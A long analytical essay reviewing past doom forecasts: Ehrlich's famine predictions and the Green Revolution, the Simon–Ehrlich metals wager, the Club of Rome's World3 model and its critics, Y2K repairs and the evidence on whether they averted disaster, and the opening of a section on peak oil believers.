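India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, or roughly 10 per cent a year, while the population grew by a little over 2 per cent a year. The increase was nearly as large as the nine million tons of wheat the United States had shipped to India in 1966. Wheat was only about a fifth of the country's grain, and total output grew more slowly. The 1968–69 harvest fell within Bean's range, and the next was only slightly above it. In 1970–71 Indian farmers harvested about 108 million tonnes of grain, far more than he had thought possible. India now grows more than 110 million tonnes of wheat alone each year.

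Better harvests did not protect everyone. When drought struck the state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, the government employed up to 5 million people on public works so that they could buy food. According to Our World in Data, the economist Jean Drèze held that the programme had averted famine, while the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated 130,000 excess deaths after correcting for unregistered deaths. Even 130,000 deaths would be far fewer than Ehrlich and the Paddocks expected in India.

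World grain yields have risen from about 1.6 tonnes per hectare in 1968 to more than 4 tonnes, slightly faster than the population, which has grown from 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion. Around 1970, about a third of people in developing countries were undernourished. The UN's food agencies estimate that about 8 per cent of the whole world's population, or some 670 million people, were undernourished in 2024. The number of hungry people has fallen much less than the proportion because the population grew.

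Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would die whatever crash programmes anyone began, so a programme that prevented those deaths proves his forecast false rather than averted. *The Population Bomb* did not start that programme, because Borlaug had been breeding wheat since the 1940s and the seed reached India two years before the book came out. Fear of famine certainly spurred the breeders and the Indian government, so the wider alarm of the 1960s deserves some credit. Ehrlich's warnings about the environmental damage from growing more food have held up better. In Punjab, for example, farmers have pumped out groundwater faster than rain replaces it.

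### Falling fertility

At first the population grew almost as fast as Ehrlich expected. It doubled from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011, taking 43 years instead of the 37 he expected. Larger harvests, not fewer births, therefore explain why the famines of the 1970s were small compared with the forecast.

The rest of Ehrlich's argument, that extra food could only postpone the disaster, depended more on fertility. Industrial countries had gone from high to low population growth as parents came to want fewer children, but in 1971 he saw no sign that most poor countries would follow. They did, as more children survived, more girls went to school and contraception spread, although the Chinese government and for a time the Indian government also used coercion.

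Women worldwide had about five children each in the late 1960s. The UN Population Fund's *State of World Population 2025* gives an average of 2.2, barely above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable in the long run. India's figure is 1.9, down from nearly six in 1960. World population is still rising by a little under 1 per cent a year, partly because the large generations born earlier are now having children. In 2024 the UN projected that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If it had kept doubling every 37 years, it would have passed 10 billion by 2025.

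### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Ehrlich's best-known defeat was over the price of metals rather than food. Julian Simon, an economist who believed that human ingenuity makes resources more plentiful, offered to bet that the price of any raw material would fall over any period longer than a year. Ehrlich accepted in 1980 with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjustment for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. By 1990 all five metals had fallen in price (Dorling, 2026, *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*). The basket had lost more than half its value, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

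*Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) tested how the two men's bet would have turned out at other times by comparing the inflation-adjusted prices of the same five metals at the start and end of ten-year periods beginning in every year from 1900. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8 per cent. He would also have won 59.5 per cent of bets lasting 25 years. His actual bet fell in one of the 15 worst ten-year periods for his side, and his best would have been 1998 to 2008.

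Some other choices of dates favour Simon. Kiel and colleagues cite McClintick and Emmett, who found that he would have won five of the ten decades of the twentieth century by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) describes another rerun, in which Paul Kedrosky found that Simon would have won bets starting in eight of the ten years of the 1980s but only four of the ten in the 1990s.

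Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky. They are right that the outcome depended heavily on the starting date, but their count is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it looks. A bet running from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with one running from 1951 to 1961, so the 99 bets cover only about ten separate decades. Ten tosses of a fair coin give six or more heads 38 per cent of the time. The average return can also mislead. If a price doubles in one decade and halves in the next, the average return is 25 per cent, yet the price is back where it began.

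Metal prices also respond to recessions, wars, cartels and speculation, so Simon's win in one ten-year bet on five metals is weak evidence for his general theory about resource scarcity, and a win for Ehrlich would have been equally weak evidence for his. The bet and its later reruns did not test whether hundreds of millions of people would starve.

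## The Club of Rome and its computer simulation

Ehrlich forecast famine from the population's doubling time and the opinions of agricultural experts. In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a broader forecast, based on a computer simulation that linked population to food, industry, resources and pollution. The Club of Rome, which commissioned the work, was a small private network that hoped to persuade governments without building a mass membership.

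### A network by invitation

In 1965 Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist with posts at Fiat and Olivetti, gave a speech in Buenos Aires warning that humanity was unprepared for the effects of rapid technological change. Alexander King, who ran scientific affairs at the OECD, an organisation of industrial countries, read the speech and contacted him. In April 1968 they gathered 36 scientists, economists and officials at the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome. *History of the Club of Rome* (Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf, 2026), the Club's own account, reports that the meeting broke down into technical and semantic disputes. A few of the participants then founded the Club at Peccei's home.

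Peccei insisted on a "non-organisation" with no headquarters, legal registration or membership list. People joined by invitation. By 1972 the Club had about seventy members of 25 nationalities and had capped its membership at one hundred. None held public office, but they included the head of a research institute in Geneva, the director of a Japanese economic research centre and King, who all dealt with governments in their daily work. Only two women belonged during Peccei's lifetime. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote the Club's most famous report, was never a member.

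The Club's founders wanted a model of the whole world economy and its environment. Their first choice of modeller failed to produce a workable plan, so in 1970 they turned to Jay Forrester, an MIT professor who had already simulated companies and cities. Forrester sketched a world model on the flight home from a Club meeting and had a working prototype a few weeks later, according to Hayes (2012). The Volkswagen Foundation then paid for a fuller version, World3. Mbewe and colleagues put the grant at $200,000, while *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a 1982 chapter from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives $250,000. Forrester's young colleague Dennis Meadows led a team of seventeen, which finished in under two years.

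Publicity started well before the results were ready. The Club arranged briefings at the OECD and the Smithsonian Institution in 1970 and 1971, and presented the findings in Moscow and Rio de Janeiro. The formal launch took place at the Smithsonian on 2 March 1972. *The Limits to Growth* sold hundreds of thousands of copies within months and has since appeared in more than thirty languages.

The technical documentation came later. *Major Global Modeling Studies* quotes a critic who blamed this order of publication on pressure from the Club. It was an awkward start, because the modellers had claimed that a main advantage of their method was that anyone could inspect the assumptions.

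### How long a resource lasts

Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, began with a point about reserves. Suppose that a reserve would last s years at the present rate of use, but use grows at a rate r each year. Its lifetime is then

lifetime = ln(rs + 1)/r

If people use one unit of a resource in the first year, and use grows continuously at a rate r, they will have used (e^(rT) − 1)/r units after T years. A reserve of s units runs out when this total equals s, which gives T = ln(1 + rs)/r. A supply that would last 100 years at constant use lasts ln(4)/0.03, or about 46 years, if use grows by 3 per cent a year. A reserve five times as large lasts only twice as long, about 92 years.

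| Resource | Years at constant use | Growth in use (% a year) | Years with growth | Years with growth and five times the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 3.0 | 46 | 92 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6 | 95 | 154 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6 | 21 | 48 |
| Oil | 31 | 3.9 | 20 | 50 |
| Gold | 11 | 4.1 | 9 | 29 |

These figures were based on known reserves, which are only what companies have found and can profitably extract. Companies keep looking for more. Read as forecasts, the figures implied that gold would run out around 1980 and oil around 1990. The book counted 455 billion barrels of known oil. In 1998, even Campbell and Laherrère thought more than twice that much conventional oil remained.

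Meadows and colleagues knew the formula was too simple. In a more detailed model of chromium, they let the price rise as the ore got poorer, so that users economised and switched to other metals. The supply then lasted 125 years, longer than the formula gave but far less than 420.

### Inside World3

World3 keeps track of quantities that build up or run down over time, which modellers call stocks. The main ones are population, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. Flows change the stocks, and for each stock the computer repeats the same sum:

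next stock = present stock + inflows − outflows

Births add to population and deaths subtract from it. Investment adds factories and machines, and wear removes them. Resources have only an outflow.

The flows depend on the stocks, which creates feedback loops. Some loops reinforce growth: more factories produce more goods, some of which are new factories, so industrial capital grows exponentially. Growth can also limit itself, as when a larger population leaves less food per person, which raises the death rate and reduces the population. Many effects are delayed. A newborn takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and some pollutants take twenty to cause illness.

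The team estimated about a hundred causal links. It had good data for some, such as how steel consumption rises with income and then levels off, but guessed at others. Nobody knew how global pollution affected life expectancy, so the modellers drew a curve on which ten times the 1970 level did almost no harm and a hundred times did a great deal. They defended such guesses by arguing that even fairly large changes in the numbers might alter the timing of events but generally left the pattern the same.

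In the "standard run", people go on behaving as they had since 1900. The simulated world begins 1970 with enough resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use, but by the book's formula they would last only 60 years if use grew by 4 per cent a year. As the best deposits run out, industry has to devote more of its capital to extraction and has less output left to invest.

The decline begins when machines wear out faster than the economy can replace them. Suppose an economy has 100 machines and five wear out each year. If it can build eight new ones, it gains three. Once mining poor ore requires so many machines that the economy can build only four, it loses one. The following year it has fewer machines and poorer ore, so the shortfall widens.

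In World3, farms depend on industry for fertiliser and fuel, so food production falls too. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, then hunger and poor health care drive up the death rate. Modellers call this pattern overshoot and collapse. The delays cause the overshoot, because growth carries people past the limit before they feel its effects. Meadows and colleagues compared this to a blindfolded driver who steers by a passenger's instructions and can stay safe only by slowing down.

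The team then tried to rescue the simulated world with better technology, mostly from 1975 onwards.

| Changes to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, with recycling that cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
| Those changes, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of food |
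| Those changes, with farm yields doubled | Pollution |
| Recycling, pollution control and perfect birth control, without the higher yields | Shortage of food, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Soil erosion, scarce resources and pollution |

Every run in the table ended in collapse before 2100. The modellers avoided collapse only when they also stopped growth, by holding families to an average of two children and investing just enough to replace worn-out capital.

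### The critics' tests

On the day of the launch, the Washington Post carried a polite but very critical review by Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, two researchers at Resources for the Future. According to the institute's own account, *Limits to the Growth Debate*, they objected that the results were very sensitive to particular and highly uncertain assumptions. If so, the modellers' main defence of their guesswork failed.

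A group at the University of Sussex tested the objection in *Models of Doom* (1973), edited by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman and others. Most of the improvements in the MIT runs happen once, while growth continues every year. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter, for instance, helps only until industry has grown fourfold, which takes about 35 years at 4 per cent a year. The Sussex group instead let technology improve a little every year, so that people kept finding resources, recycling more and polluting less. This delayed the simulated collapse and could prevent it.

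Meadows and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument, pointing out that each further improvement tends to cost more than the last. A sugar factory that removed all the organic waste from its water would pay 100 times as much as one that removed 30 per cent. Steady progress is therefore also an assumption, and the Sussex runs could not show that it would continue. They did show that the collapse depended on the modellers' assumptions about technology, which mattered because The Limits to Growth presented collapse as the basic tendency of the world system.

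The Yale economist William Nordhaus attacked the whole approach in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", a 1973 paper on Forrester's earlier model. But in an interview for *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, he credited the MIT group with trying to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression.

Nordhaus returned to the subject in 1992, when three of the original team published an update, *Beyond the Limits*. In *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992), he found the structure of World3 almost unchanged. The team had made seven adjustments, one of which lowered the resources needed per unit of output because real industry had become more efficient in using them. This was a small concession to the critics, since the new version lowered the figure only once and still left out continuing progress.

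Nordhaus also proposed a simpler model that makes the disagreement easier to see. Output depends on labour, natural resources, land and capital, to which he gave weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Let the amount of land stay fixed, capital grow in step with output, population grow at a rate n and resource use fall at a rate μ. If technology improves at a rate h and the weights stay constant, income per head grows at

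(h − 0.2n − 0.1μ)/0.8

If population rises by 1 per cent a year and resource use falls by 2 per cent a year, people grow richer as long as technology improves by more than a modest 0.4 per cent a year.

The constant weights are a weak point because they imply that people can replace scarce resources fairly easily with labour, machines or something else. Nordhaus acknowledged that if substitution is difficult, the weight of the scarcest input rises towards one. Output then falls almost as fast as the supply of that input, however much capital there is. World3 is close to this second case because it did not allow technology to substitute for resources. The dispute therefore depended on how easily resources can be replaced and how fast technology improves, and a simulation could not establish either.

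Events since 1972 have supported Nordhaus's view of resources. Oil companies learned to fracture shale, and plant breeders raised crop yields. Pollution is a harder case, because a metal's price rises when it becomes scarce, but a factory pays nothing to emit carbon dioxide unless a government makes it pay. Nordhaus agreed that markets would not solve such problems by themselves. He thought it reckless to dismiss ecological concerns, and wrote that past false alarms did "not mean that the woods are safe".

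### Was it a prediction?

The modellers' standard reply to anyone who compared their curves with events was that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They left the vertical scales off their graphs to discourage people from reading them as predictions. They said they were studying patterns of behaviour, just as anyone who throws a ball into the air knows that it will slow down, stop and fall, even without knowing how high it will go.

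This is a fair defence against critics who treated the table of reserves as a timetable. But Meadows and colleagues also made a conditional forecast with a deadline, writing that without a major change in the present system, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". The ball comparison also assumes the point at issue, because people know from experience that balls fall, but nobody had seen a world economy reach its limits.

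### Comparisons with later data

World3 still has both defenders and critics. Its defenders check it against new data, and Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, has published several of these checks. According to an encyclopaedia entry on *The Limits to Growth*, he used UN data in 2014 to argue that events had almost exactly matched the standard run. The critics include the computer scientist Ben Recht, who has compared World3 with AI forecasts.

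Gaya Herrington got a more mixed result in 2021, when she compared data with four scenarios from a later version of the model. Two scenarios fitted best. One starts with more resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other has rapid technical progress and a much gentler decline. The scenario in which people deliberately stabilise the world fitted worst. In *The Limits to Growth model* (2022), Herrington nevertheless described the model as "still prescient 50 years later".

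In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters so that its curves came closer to the historical record, then ran it forward. The simulation still showed overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

All three comparisons rely mainly on years in which the simulated world was still growing. During that phase, a model with a limit and a model without one give nearly the same figures. For example, a quantity that initially grows at 3 per cent a year multiplies by 2.46 in thirty years if it has no limit. If it follows a logistic curve (the S-shaped path behind Hubbert's method) with a ceiling at ten times its starting level, it multiplies by 2.32. The difference is only 6 per cent, which could easily fall within the errors of global statistics. Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios illustrate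 the problem, since they tracked the data about equally well but lead to very different futures.

The choice of data adds further doubt. In the 1972 model, "pollution" meant a mixture of long-lived substances such as lead, mercury and pesticides, for which no world total exists. Turner and Herrington sensibly used carbon dioxide as a stand-in, but a rise in carbon dioxide does not confirm a curve that the modellers drew for the health effects of poisons.

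Even a perfect fit up to the turning point would not show whether the model is right about the collapse. The modellers agreed with their critics on this, and wrote that the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends, because people would surely change their behaviour once decline set in. Nebel and colleagues could tune the parameters only to the years of growth, because no data existed for the decline.

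Predicted turning points that have already passed are a better test, and the model's record on them is poor. In the main scenario of the 1992 update, as Nordhaus describes it, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 per cent over the next three decades. In fact it has risen. According to EncycloReader, the original model's reference run had world population peaking at 7 billion in 2030, but the population passed that level in 2011 and is still growing. Defenders can reply that the dates were never meant to be exact, but they would then need to say how late a peak could come before it counted against the model. The 1972 book gives only an outer limit of about a century.

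### Persuading the powerful

The Club's strategy was to inform leaders early and privately. Anitra Thorhaug, a long-standing member, described it to Mbewe and colleagues as "whispering into the ears of those in power". This let a few well-connected people act quickly and talk to both sides in the Cold War, without having to simplify their message to recruit members. Heads of state came to the Club's meetings in the 1970s. In 1987 it sent Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev a memo urging them to limit arms sales to poorer countries, and Gorbachev answered favourably.

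Access of this kind is easier to document than influence. In 1972 the Club's executive committee called for a significant change of direction within the decade. No major government made an end to economic growth its goal, although related modelling did influence population policy in China. A minister who accepted the argument would still have had to defend lower growth to voters, and the Club had no local branches or mass membership to help. Its greatest success was with the public, through a paperback that reached far more people than any private briefing, but it gave those readers no organisation to join.

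The informal structure also left the Club dependent on Peccei and on donors. After Peccei died in 1984, King became president and gave the Club a permanent secretariat in Paris. Money ran short in the 1990s as early supporters withdrew, and by the early 2000s the Club was at risk of closing. When Anders Wijkman became co-president in 2012, he found it "in a bit of a crisis". At one point its secretary general worked without pay, and unexpected support from a Chinese entrepreneur kept the Club going.

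The Club has since recovered. By its own count it now has more than 150 active members and 35 national associations, with a secretariat in Winterthur, Switzerland, and an office in Brussels. In 2022 it published *Earth for All*, with scenarios from a new simulation by Jorgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*. *Earth for All* gives more attention to poverty and inequality, and argues that the world must tackle them before it can solve its ecological problems. Thorhaug values the Club's newer campaigns but regrets that it has moved away from modelling the world as a single system.

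## Y2K repairs and what the uneven effort shows

Programmers could check for Y2K faults by setting a computer's clock forward to 2000 and seeing what broke. There was no similar test for the guesses about pollution in the World3 model, because they concerned the whole planet.

### The fault and its repairs

A program usually works out a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1965, a program that stores two digits gives

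1999: 99 − 65 = 34

2000: 00 − 65 = −65

Someone born in 1965 turns 35 in 2000, but a program that subtracts two-digit years calculates 00 minus 65 and gets −65. One program might stop at a negative age, another might use −65 in later calculations, and one that ignored the minus sign would treat a 35-year-old as a pensioner. Comparisons fail for the same reason. A card that expires in 00 appears to have expired long before 99, and a file sorted by date puts January 2000 ahead of everything from 1999.

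Storing years as two digits had been a sensible way to save space. A standard punch card held only 80 characters, and computer memory cost roughly a million times as much in 1960 as in 1999, according to a 1999 essay in The New York Review of Books. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had written such programs himself. According to *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by an engineer who had led Deloitte's Y2K consulting, Greenspan told Congress that he had been proud of the space he saved and had never expected the programs to last more than a few years.

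The thorough repair was to widen the year field to four digits, so that the calculation became 2000 − 1965 = 35. Because a field's width is part of a database's structure, programmers also had to change every program that read the file, and often the programs that used their output. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" drew wide attention to the fault, told Columbia Engineering that a bank could easily have more than 50,000 programs.

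A cheaper repair, windowing, left the stored dates alone and added a rule for reading them. With a pivot year of 30, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. It can then subtract 1965 from 2000 and get 35. But the window covers only a hundred years, so a customer born in 1925 appears to have been born in 2025. The pivot also has to suit the data. Thomas describes start-up software in some personal computers that read 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079. This worked for the machine's clock, which never had to show a date before 1980, but would turn a birth year of 1965 into 2065.

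The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned that faults could return in windowed systems as a pivot year approached, or when two systems with different pivots exchanged dates. If one system used 30 as its pivot and the other used 50, the first would treat a loan due in "40" as due in 1940 and the second would treat it as due in 2040. Many organisations abroad used an even quicker fix and set their clocks back.

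The leap year added a separate fault. A year divisible by four is a leap year unless it is also divisible by 100, but years divisible by 400 are always leap years. So 1900 had no 29 February but 2000 did, and a program that took 00 for 1900 might reject 29 February 2000. Programmers who knew only the four-year rule got 2000 right by luck, as Thomas points out, while those who also knew the 100-year rule but not the 400-year rule got it wrong.

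The most frightening forecasts depended on chips embedded in machinery, which were harder to rewrite than a payroll program. Most of these chips had no calendar. A car's computer counts miles or running hours to decide when a service is due. Estimates of how many devices would fail varied widely. A British government report cited research in which about 5 per cent of embedded systems failed their tests, but 50 to 80 per cent of the more sophisticated ones did. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which three had a fault. Those three were 0.4 per cent of the total, but Kraft could not ignore them because a faulty controller might undercook food.

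### Money, coordination and testing

Nobody knows what the repairs cost. The Senate committee collected most of the estimates below. The last two are forecasts that The New York Review of Books reported before the date change.

| Source of estimate | United States ($ billion) | World ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget (federal government only) | 8.3 | |
| Commerce Department | about 100 | |
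| International Data Corporation | 134 | 320 |
| Gartner Group, consultants | 150–225 | |
| A Newsweek journalist | | 500 |
| Gartner Group, forecast | | 600 |
| Morgan Stanley, forecast | | about 85 |

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded, put private spending worldwide at $200 billion. The estimates differ partly because organisations counted different things. Many assumed a price of $1 per line of code, although the actual price fell from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few cents as automatic tools improved. Others included new computers. The Commerce Department noted that some firms were only bringing forward planned purchases, so not all of the money was an extra cost of Y2K. Australia's official total was A$12 billion. Quiggin suspects this is too high because the federal government, which had a more systematic programme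 than most, expected to spend A$544 million.

Companies made most of the repairs, and governments pushed them to. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen, which formed more than twenty working groups of federal agencies and trade associations. Congress limited the liability of companies that shared information about their systems in good faith. A year later the country was still badly prepared for system failures. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that the emergency agency's contingency plans were in draft and that there was no national plan for keeping critical infrastructure running.

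By mid-December 1999 the Office of Management and Budget reported that 99.9 per cent of the federal government's mission-critical systems were ready, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999). Such progress reports could mislead. Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University relays a consultant's account in which a middle manager with ten faulty systems might tell his superior that six were repaired when he had only signed a contract to repair them.

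Other countries started later. About 120 sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen recalled that probably half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries came to the next meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort.

Tests revealed faults that nobody had predicted. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at its Sterling Heights assembly plant to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, so no one could get in or out, and the workers' time clocks stopped working. A hospital in Portland, Oregon, rehearsed a power cut and found that electricians had wired its new MRI scanners to the backup generators incorrectly. The wiring fault was unrelated to dates, but it would have mattered in any blackout.

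Organisations called in extra staff for the night of the date change and prepared to run equipment by hand. The president's council watched events around the clock from 30 December to 3 January, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000), and stayed open until after the leap day.

### Recorded failures

Some systems showed the fault years before 2000 because they handled dates in the future. In the late 1980s the British retailer Marks & Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its computer had read the expiry date, in 2000, as 1900. In 1992 a school in Winona, Minnesota, invited Mary Bandar, who was 104, to join a class of four-year-olds, because a computer stored her birth year only as "88".

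Industrial failures could cost much more. On 31 December 1996 an aluminium smelter shut down because its control program subtracted the day of the year from 366 and could not accept an answer of zero. Four-digit years would not have prevented this leap-year fault. The shutdown damaged equipment, but staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time to override the same program and save millions of dollars. The account that Thomas quotes places the first smelter in Western Australia in one sentence and New Zealand in another. In December 1999, card machines made by Racal failed and delayed thousands of British retailers and their customers.

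The Senate committee listed hundreds of reported failures after the date change. These are among the more consequential.

| System | Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence satellites | Ground station failed shortly after midnight GMT | Degraded service |
| Medicare, US | Fault in electronic transfers through a bank | $50 million in payments arrived a day late |
| Navajo Nation police | Seven of eight dispatch servers failed | Staff dispatched officers by hand until 19 January |
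| Central court in Bari, Italy | System erased data from 1999 | Lost records |
| Nuclear plant, Ukraine | System failure | Plant generated 45 per cent less power |
| Heating in Russia's far east | Boiler pump failed | 8,900 people lost heat |

Most of the other entries were trivial, such as 800 slot machines in Delaware that shut down when they read the date as 1 January 1900. The committee could not verify each report or establish that Y2K was the cause, and pumps and reactors fail for many other reasons.

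Repairs caused some failures too. Manatee County in Florida sent 20,000 customers their utility bills a month late after its staff made changes to prepare for 2000. Lamonts Apparel, an American chain of 38 department stores, blamed its bankruptcy partly on the unexpected cost of fixing its computers.

### Countries, firms and schools that did little

Countries put very different amounts of effort into Y2K repairs. This created a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher decide who receives a treatment, in this case the repairs. English-speaking countries ran large campaigns, while Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and confined its repairs to critical systems. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British private-sector group, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. The United States and Australia planned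 to withdraw most embassy staff from some countries they considered unprepared.

Preparation was also uneven inside the United States. Surveys found that many of the country's more than 23 million small businesses were not ready. In a government report of August 1999, only 28 per cent of 3,500 school districts said they had converted all their systems. Yet the electricity stayed on in Italy, and American small businesses and schools reopened in January with few serious problems.

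In the blog post *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin (2005), an Australian economist who had been sceptical before the date, noted that countries which did almost nothing were unaffected and called this "clear evidence that the risks were overstated". He argued more carefully in his journal article that organisations were used to computer errors and had ways to work around them, and that engineers already built critical equipment to fail safely. For example, the gates at a level crossing drop if the power goes off. He therefore favoured early repair for the few systems that had to run continuously and "fix on failure" for everything else. He thought most of the money went on eliminating faults that staff could have corrected in January.

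Quiggin also argued that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero. That inference is too confident, because a country that should have expected one critical failure in 1999 and two in 2000 would still have had a 37 per cent chance of none in 1999 if failures were independent. Accounting programs also process future dates and can fail early, while a machine's clock fails only when the date arrives, so Gartner expected a spike in failures of embedded systems at midnight.

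Engineers and officials had several replies, the best of which is that countries shared repairs. Late starters could buy tools and download corrections that early starters had paid to develop, and they learned from others which power-station and telephone equipment was safe. Multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and put pressure on local suppliers. That night, an Ace Hardware store in Saipan displayed the year as 1900, and the company sent a correction to all its stores before midnight reached the United States. Quiggin doubts that shared information could help much if engineers really had to check vast numbers of separate devices. He also asks why Australia should not have waited and used other countries' results, as Italy did. But some countries had to start first, and a country that waited risked the others not finishing in time.

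The defenders' argument that some countries depended less on computers is weaker. It works for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and old mainframes should have made less advanced countries more vulnerable. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries using an index adjusted for the number of automated systems. The index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, yet results were roughly comparable. Having fewer computers can't explain a gap that remains after this adjustment, although using them for less important work might. Falling prices explain more. If the price of repairing a line of code fell from $1.50 to 3 cents, a country that started late could do the same work for a fiftieth of the money.

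Officials also said that organisations had corrected many faults quickly and quietly. The president's council cited surveys in which more than 70 per cent of companies had experienced Y2K faults before 2000, almost none of which the public noticed. Quiggin replies, fairly, that this was "fix on failure", meaning repairing systems only once they fail, and that it evidently worked.

Unreported faults leave a gap in the record. De Jager pointed out that a bank which admitted it couldn't move money between accounts would risk a run, and Senator Bennett said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But a corrupted payroll is far easier to hide than a blackout. The Senate committee's list hints at these less visible failures, with faults at more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France and at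 about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain, which had campaigned much harder. The surveys may not be comparable, but the difference is what one would expect if repairs prevented many small failures.

### Whether anyone averted a disaster

The value of the comparison depends on how much the laggards really did. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the fault was dangerous or mild, and that a mild fault would leave 99 per cent of countries quiet on 1 January. After seeing a quiet country, the chance that the fault was dangerous is

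(chance of quiet if dangerous) / (chance of quiet if dangerous + 0.99)

The figures below are invented, but they show the effect.

| What the country did | Chance of quiet if the fault was dangerous | Chance of danger, after a quiet night |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough repairs | 95% | 49% |
| Late repairs to critical systems | 70% | 41% |
| Nothing | 20% | 17% |

The quiet night in the United States therefore provided almost no evidence about the danger. If a country that had done nothing had also had a quiet night, that would have been strong evidence against the danger, but Italy had repaired some critical systems. The Senate committee also thought that outsiders had underestimated how much work countries that were behind did in the last two months of 1999.

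Quiggin's comparison is thus good evidence that checking everything brought little benefit over repairing the most important systems late and cheaply. It also counts heavily against the forecast that one country's failures would spread through trade and power networks and bring down the rest. It can't show what would have happened if banks, telephone companies and power stations everywhere had left their software alone. Direct tests are better evidence for that. Chrysler's drill showed what would have happened to the doors and time clocks at its plant without repairs. In the comments on Quiggin's later essay, an engineer who had worked on software for medical laboratories recalled faults that would have affected a company testing millions of patients in Queensland. Samples spoil and some results are urgent, so a backlog could have harmed people. Quiggin agreed that such systems needed repair.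 Their failure would have been serious, but far less severe than the collapse of civilisation.

Nothing goes wrong after either a necessary repair or an unnecessary one, so people easily mistake successful prevention for a false alarm. Another programmer who commented on Quiggin's essay complained that the press would write a negative story either way. It would report wasted money if people prepared and nothing happened, and say they should have seen it coming if they didn't prepare and something went wrong.

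Inside organisations, though, the incentives favoured spending. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get modest credit for saving money, but might face blame or a lawsuit if one broke down. A manager who recommended checking everything could always credit the checks if little went wrong in January. Quiggin thinks this explains why the English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily, spent so much. Even doubters had reason to keep quiet. Umpleby reports that the manager of a large British project privately expected only small effects but did not tell his superiors, because he needed their support to get the changes made.

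The official reviews did little to correct for these incentives. The Senate committee and the International Y2K Cooperation Center both declared the effort a success, and Australia accounted for its A$12 billion in a 17-page report that did not try to compare costs and benefits. A better review would have collected the results of tests on unrepaired systems, estimated the cost of each failure the tests revealed, and compared it with the cost of fixing the fault early or late. Quiggin wrote in 2005 that no government had made any serious evaluation.

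## Surveys and forum archives of peak oil believers

Peak oil believers are better documented than the people who expected Y2K to cause collapse. They met mostly on websites that archived their posts, and a researcher surveyed them while the movement was at its height. The records of the Y2K repairs contain much more about computers and budgets than about the people who expected collapse.

### Who answered the surveys

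Matthew Schneider-Mayerson studied peakists for a doctorate in American studies at the University of Minnesota. *Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, Peak Oil. Apocalyptic Environmentalism and Libertarian Political Culture* (Bello, 2021) dates most of the research to between 2007 and 2011. His two surveys, with 1,000 and 600 respondents, drew on readers of two blogs, according to Resilience's *Peak Oil* (2017), a review by the peakist Frank Kaminski. James Howard Kunstler, author of *The Long Emergency*, wrote one blog. Kathy McMahon, a clinical psychologist who called herself "Peak Shrink", wrote the other, about people's distress over oil depletion. Both bloggers posted links to one of the surveys.

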